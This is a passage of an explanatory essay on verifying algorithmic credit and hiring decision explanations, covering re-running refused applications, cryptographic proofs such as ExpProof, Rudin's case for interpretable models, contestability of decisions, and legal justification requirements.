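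Connecticut's new law on AI in employment, which takes effect in October 2027, may provide a better test. It requires employers to give notice of their tools and the data those tools analyse. According to Cunningham and Witt, earlier versions of the bill would also have required employers to state the core reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators removed that duty. Under the law, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, but courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing. Judges will have to decide how much weight to give that testing, and whether to ask what data the auditor used.

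## Checking an explanation against the model, and asking for a justification

Checking an explanation against the model requires the model, the applicant's data and the notice, but the people with the most reason to check rarely have all three.

### Who could detect a mismatch

An applicant usually has only one notice, so she can't tell whether the reason it gives is a true fact about her that the model ignored. In principle, she could submit many slightly different applications and look for contradictions in the replies. But Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that one customer can't realistically collect enough decisions and explanations to do this, and they cite research showing that such audits are hard in any case.

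Applicants might learn more by comparing the explanations they receive. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, imagine a law school that uses an opaque admissions model and explains each rejection with a simple formula that approximates the model's decisions for similar applicants. Two rejected applicants could discover that each one's formula would have admitted the other.

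A consumer group with many people's data and results could use software described in *ExplainerPFN* (2026) to estimate how much each factor mattered, without access to the model. But the estimates describe patterns in the data. When two factors overlap, the estimates may not show which one the lender's model used, so the group couldn't prove that a notice was false.

The lender's validators, the staff who test its models, can usually run the model as often as they like. But they work for the lender, and they may lack full access if another firm supplied the model.

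A regulator can check an explanation more independently. The EU's AI Act allows market surveillance authorities to see source code, as Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*. The regulator also needs the model's learned weights, because its behaviour also depends on them, and the applicant's data as they stood on the day of the decision. A court that receives secret material under the European trade-secret procedure needs the same things, and probably an expert to run the model.

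### Re-running a refusal

In the invented credit model from earlier, an applicant with late payments, high card use and a thin file scored 560 and needed 660. Suppose her notice gives "late payments" and "too many recent inquiries" as the reasons.

A validator can check this notice only if the lender kept the exact version of the model, her data as the model received them, the reference point, and the settings of the explanation software. Lenders retrain their models and credit files change, so a check using the current versions would test a different decision. The validator first runs the saved model on the saved data. If the result isn't 560, the records are wrong or another model made the decision, and the lender has to find out which before the check continues.

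Next, the validator changes the stated factors. Removing the late payments raises the score to 600, so they are a real reason. Changing the number of inquiries never moves the score, whatever the other factors are, so the notice is wrong to list it. The validator should also change factors that the notice leaves out. Removing the high card use adds 95 points, more than twice as much as removing the late payments, so the notice has probably omitted a principal reason. Some factors matter only together, so the validator should change them in combination too. Three yes-or-no factors have only eight combinations, but with hundreds of factors the validator can only try a sample.

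The validator can then compute the reasons with a second method, preferably an exact one, because that can expose approximation errors. *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents the first algorithm that uses neural network verification to compute exact SHAP values. The algorithm can also stop early and give guaranteed upper and lower limits. If those limits put card use's contribution between 60 and 70 points and the lender's everyday software reports 40 for the same comparison, the software is wrong.

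*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that Shapley attributions can be misleading for some models, so even exact values don't settle which reasons belong in the notice.

Finally, the validator should check a random sample of letters as customers received them, because a letter can omit or misstate a reason that was calculated correctly, as allegedly happened at Earnest. If 2% of notices are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the lender can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. A lender that refuses 100,000 people a year could still be sending nearly 1,000 wrong notices annually. Refusals that employees decide by hand need a separate sample, because a general sample may include very few of them.

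### Cryptographic proofs

An outsider who can't run the model has to trust that the lender explained the same model it used to make the decision. A dishonest lender could use one model to make decisions and another to generate explanations. It could also rerun its explanation software until it got a convenient explanation. Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof to prevent both without revealing the model.

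Before it receives any applications, the lender publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. With each decision, the lender sends the applicant a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, a small file showing that the lender did the calculation correctly with the committed model. The applicant's own software checks the proof, and the check fails if the lender has substituted different weights. Neither the commitment nor the proof reveals the weights.

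ExpProof also stops the lender from choosing the altered copies of the applicant's data that LIME uses. The lender commits to one random number in advance and the applicant supplies another. The sum of the two numbers determines the copies, so neither side controls them.

In tests on three public datasets, including two about credit, the lender's side took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof for a neural network with standard LIME. The applicant's side took 0.12 seconds to check it, and the file was about 13 kilobytes. A version that first searches for the boundary between approval and refusal took almost five minutes. At 1.5 minutes each, 100,000 refusals would occupy one server for 104 days, but a large lender could split the work across several servers. However, the networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units, and the server had 64 processors. Rounding the weights to suit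 the cryptography also reduced accuracy by about 1%. A commercial model with hundreds of inputs could require much more computation.

A valid proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME gave a good explanation. In Katakam's test, LIME gave poor explanations when inputs interacted, and a lender could attach a valid proof to one just as poor. The proof also doesn't cover errors in the applicant's file or the wording of the letter.

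Yadav and colleagues add that a lender could train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations. To rule this out, the lender would also have to prove how it trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) lets a lender prove that its XGBoost model came from running a given training procedure on a dataset it had committed to, while keeping both the model and the data secret. This should rule out a hidden training objective that makes the explanations look innocent, but the dataset could still be skewed.

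### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin proposes avoiding the mismatch by using an interpretable model. In a 2019 article, which Babic and Cohen discuss, Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation is a second model that imitates the first. The second model must be wrong for some people unless it imitates the first perfectly, in which case the lender could use it instead.

This is a strong argument against methods that build an imitation of the model, such as LIME. It's weaker against a counterfactual that the lender finds by running the actual model, because the counterfactual is true of that model even though it leaves a lot out.

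Rudin also disputes that simple models are less accurate. When the data are well prepared and consist of meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments, Rudin finds that complex models often do no better than simple ones. The best-known example involves COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three short rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. This shows that secrecy added little to COMPAS's accuracy, though both models could be inaccurate.

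Rudin argues more generally that for many problems, a large number of different models perform about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

The opposing argument is that interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best interpretable model can't outperform the best model overall and may do worse. Dziugaite and colleagues showed this formally in 2020. Babic and Cohen accept that requiring interpretability can reduce performance on images or genetic data, where a model may have millions of inputs that mean nothing individually.

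Credit data are closer to the kind that supports Rudin's argument. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, trained two decision trees on 1,000 German credit records. A tree at most three questions deep was right 73% of the time, and one with no depth limit was right 68% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the paper uses the deeper tree to illustrate a badly fitted model, and calling everyone a good risk would have been right 70% of the time. Górski cites research in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough. In Blattner and colleagues' test, however, the simple model was clearly less accurate than the complex one, though it was also unusually crude. A lender that puts real effort into a simple model will probably lose little accuracy, but it should measure the loss on its own data.

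Babic and Cohen would make interpretable models the default and require a company to show why it needs an opaque one. They don't want to ban opaque models, partly because a ban could hold back new technology. For allocating donated organs and for criminal justice, they think an interpretable model may be worth a substantial loss of accuracy.

### When the explanation is right and the decision is wrong

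A perfectly faithful explanation can describe a bad decision. If a lender refuses a reliable borrower because its model is wrong about people like her, an accurate notice shows her how the lender made the mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what she would need to get the decision reversed.

They judge the lender by its own policy. Suppose the lender wants to approve people whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ. Let p(x) be the real chance of repaying for people with characteristics x. The lender has only a model's estimate of that chance, p̂, and a file x̃ that records the person's characteristics and may contain mistakes.

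Correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ

Actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

When these differ, they call the decision "epistemically contestable", meaning that it is not the decision her characteristics warrant. It is "normatively contestable" if it is wrong about her as an individual, for example because she would have repaid. They also define two weaker faults. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the lender would decide wrongly about someone similar to her. A model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate is wrong for someone similar, even if the error changes no decision.

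An explanation can reveal these weaker faults when it conflicts with common sense. The deep tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. LIME also gave loan size a positive weight. Most people would expect a larger request to hurt an application, so something is wrong with the model.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove how much LIME can establish in such a case. Suppose that more income never lowers anyone's real chance of repaying, but LIME gives income a negative weight w. The model must then be somewhere inaccurate if

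average squared error of LIME's formula < w² × Var(income)

The error and the variance are both calculated over the altered copies that LIME generates. The theorem assumes that these copies stay within a fixed distance of the applicant and that each factor varies independently.

The proof starts by assuming that the model is right about everyone nearby. Its estimates would then never fall as income rose. A falling line fits such estimates best when they are flat, and its error is then equal to the right-hand side. So if LIME's falling line has a smaller error than that, the model must be wrong about someone nearby.

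But the lender's decision about the applicant may still be correct. In their counterexample, income runs from 0 to 1 and equals the real chance of repaying, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 50%. The model's estimate rises to 100% at an income of 0.5 and then falls. For an applicant with an income of 0.6, the estimate is 80%, but the real chance is 60%. LIME reports with no error that the estimate is falling, so the theorem applies. Yet the lender is right to approve her, because her real chance is also above 50%, and it decides correctly about everyone whose income is within 0.1 of hers.

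The same model gives an applicant with an income of 0.20 an estimate of 40%, so the lender refuses her. At an income of 0.26 the estimate is 52%, and the lender approves. She could point out that someone almost identical to her got a loan. But the real chances are 20% and 26%, so the lender's mistake was approving the other applicant.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, the method that finds short if-then rules. An odd explanation may still be good grounds for suspicion, because these results concern only what an explanation can prove. If a lender learns that its model rewards people for borrowing more, it should investigate, even though the applicant hasn't shown that the lender owes her a loan.

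### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

The most straightforward ground for reversing a decision is wrong data. If a loan applicant proves that an entry in her file is false, and the model approves her once it is corrected, the lender cannot keep refusing her without doubting its own model. An explanation can help her find the error. If the notice gives overdue debt as the reason, she can look for the debt and may find that it belongs to somebody with the same name.

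The notice has to mention the right factor, though, and the applicant has to see the value the lender recorded. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want lenders to show people their data and let them try a limited number of alternative inputs. In the invented credit model, the applicant could learn that correcting a false entry for card use would not be enough by itself, so she would know to check the rest of her file.

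Another ground is that models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about one person, because training involves arbitrary choices, such as a random starting number. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve her. Then 70 are wrong if she should get the loan and 30 are wrong if she shouldn't, so a model picked at random from this set had at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

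This shows that the decision was partly luck, but not that refusing her was a mistake. If the lender picked one of the 70 models and refusal was correct, she has no claim under its policy. The calculation also assumes that her data are right and that the lender has no good reason to prefer one model. It is most useful as a reason for a person to review the case again.

She might also have relevant evidence that the model never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces earlier drafts. In credit, the evidence might be savings, which SCHUFA's score ignores. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information does not increase the average number of mistakes an ideal model makes. But a real lender has no model that includes her evidence, so she would have to persuade an employee.

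They argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to much of this. The right to express a point of view under Article 22, for example, could include submitting new evidence. A GDPR recital also calls for companies to correct inaccurate data and reduce the risk of error. The case is weaker for a right to try out inputs and to learn how equally good models disagree, which they say the law only "arguably" covers. They also assume that the lender wants to follow its own policy correctly, and they leave open who should supply the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict.

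### Justification instead of explanation

Górski thinks the law should require a justification of the decision rather than a description of the model. The argument uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to justify a ruling by giving the facts, the relevant law, and an argument that connects them, but doesn't have to describe the brain activity that led to it. Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions in the same way and calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction".

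On this view, a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score it bought, just as a court can't justify a judgment only by citing an expert witness. Górski reads the EU's Consumer Credit Directive this way because it requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) similarly argues that explanations can help with audits but can't by themselves make a decision legitimate.

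Górski is right that most applicants can't use a list of SHAP values. In earlier studies by Górski and others, lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of explanation tools. But SCHUFA's published points suggest that numerical weights can be useful to consumers when the model is simple, although Górski says they are of no use to them.

The larger problem is that a persuasive justification may have nothing to do with the decision. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield accepts this, and thinks a bank can give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as low income, even if something else caused the refusal. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but says that the gap between the planes had grown too wide. Both are good reasons to slow down. But the next time they meet thick cloud, the second pilot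 won't expect the leader to slow, and the planes may collide. A refused applicant can likewise waste a year acting on a legitimate but false reason.

They add that the law tolerates this in human judges because people often don't know their own motives. That reason doesn't apply to a simple model, since anyone can see how it reached its result.

US and European law are closer to Babic and Cohen than to Hadfield, because they require lenders to explain what they actually did. Górski's standard would fit these rules if the justification had to start from the factors the lending model actually used. Otherwise, lenders could give the kind of pretext that discrimination law tries to expose. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, supported by logical rules because language models can invent facts. That risk makes it more necessary to check the justification against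 the lending model's calculation.

Babic and Cohen go too far, however, when they call explanation software "insincere by design". They compare it to a court clerk who notices that everyone granted parole one morning had a high school equivalency diploma, and tells a prisoner who was refused parole that it was because he didn't have one. But explanation software can run the model again with one fact changed, while the clerk can only look for patterns in the judge's past decisions. Giving two applicants different explanations isn't insincere either. In the invented credit model, high card use lowers the score more for someone with a thin file, so both explanations can be true.

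### What each remedy would detect

The table compares the remedies for an applicant who suspects that her refusal was a mistake.

| Remedy | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The lender shows her the data it used | False or outdated entries | A true fact that the model ignored but the notice cites |
| A validator or regulator re-runs sampled refusals | Factors the model never used, larger factors left out, letters that differ from the calculation | A model that misjudges good borrowers |
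| Cryptographic proof | A substituted model or an altered explanation | A poor explanation method, wrong data |
| Interpretable model, published in full | Wrong totals and strange rules, which anyone can find | Relevant facts outside the model, or a second model that the lender keeps secret |
| Comparison of equally good models | Refusals that depended on arbitrary choices in training | Errors that all the models share |
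| Justification and human review | Evidence the model never considered | A good argument unrelated to the real reason |

Re-running refused applications through the model is the only check that tests the whole notice against the decision, including the wording of the letter. It also takes fairly little work, since a few hundred notices can reveal a common fault. Proofs and published models mainly help people who don't trust the lender or the regulator to run this test properly. For the applicant, the most useful first step is probably to see her recorded data, because she can recognise a false entry without understanding the model. If by the time she complains the lender hasn't saved the version of the model that refused her, the rest may be impossible to check, because neither a regulator nor a court can run that version again.
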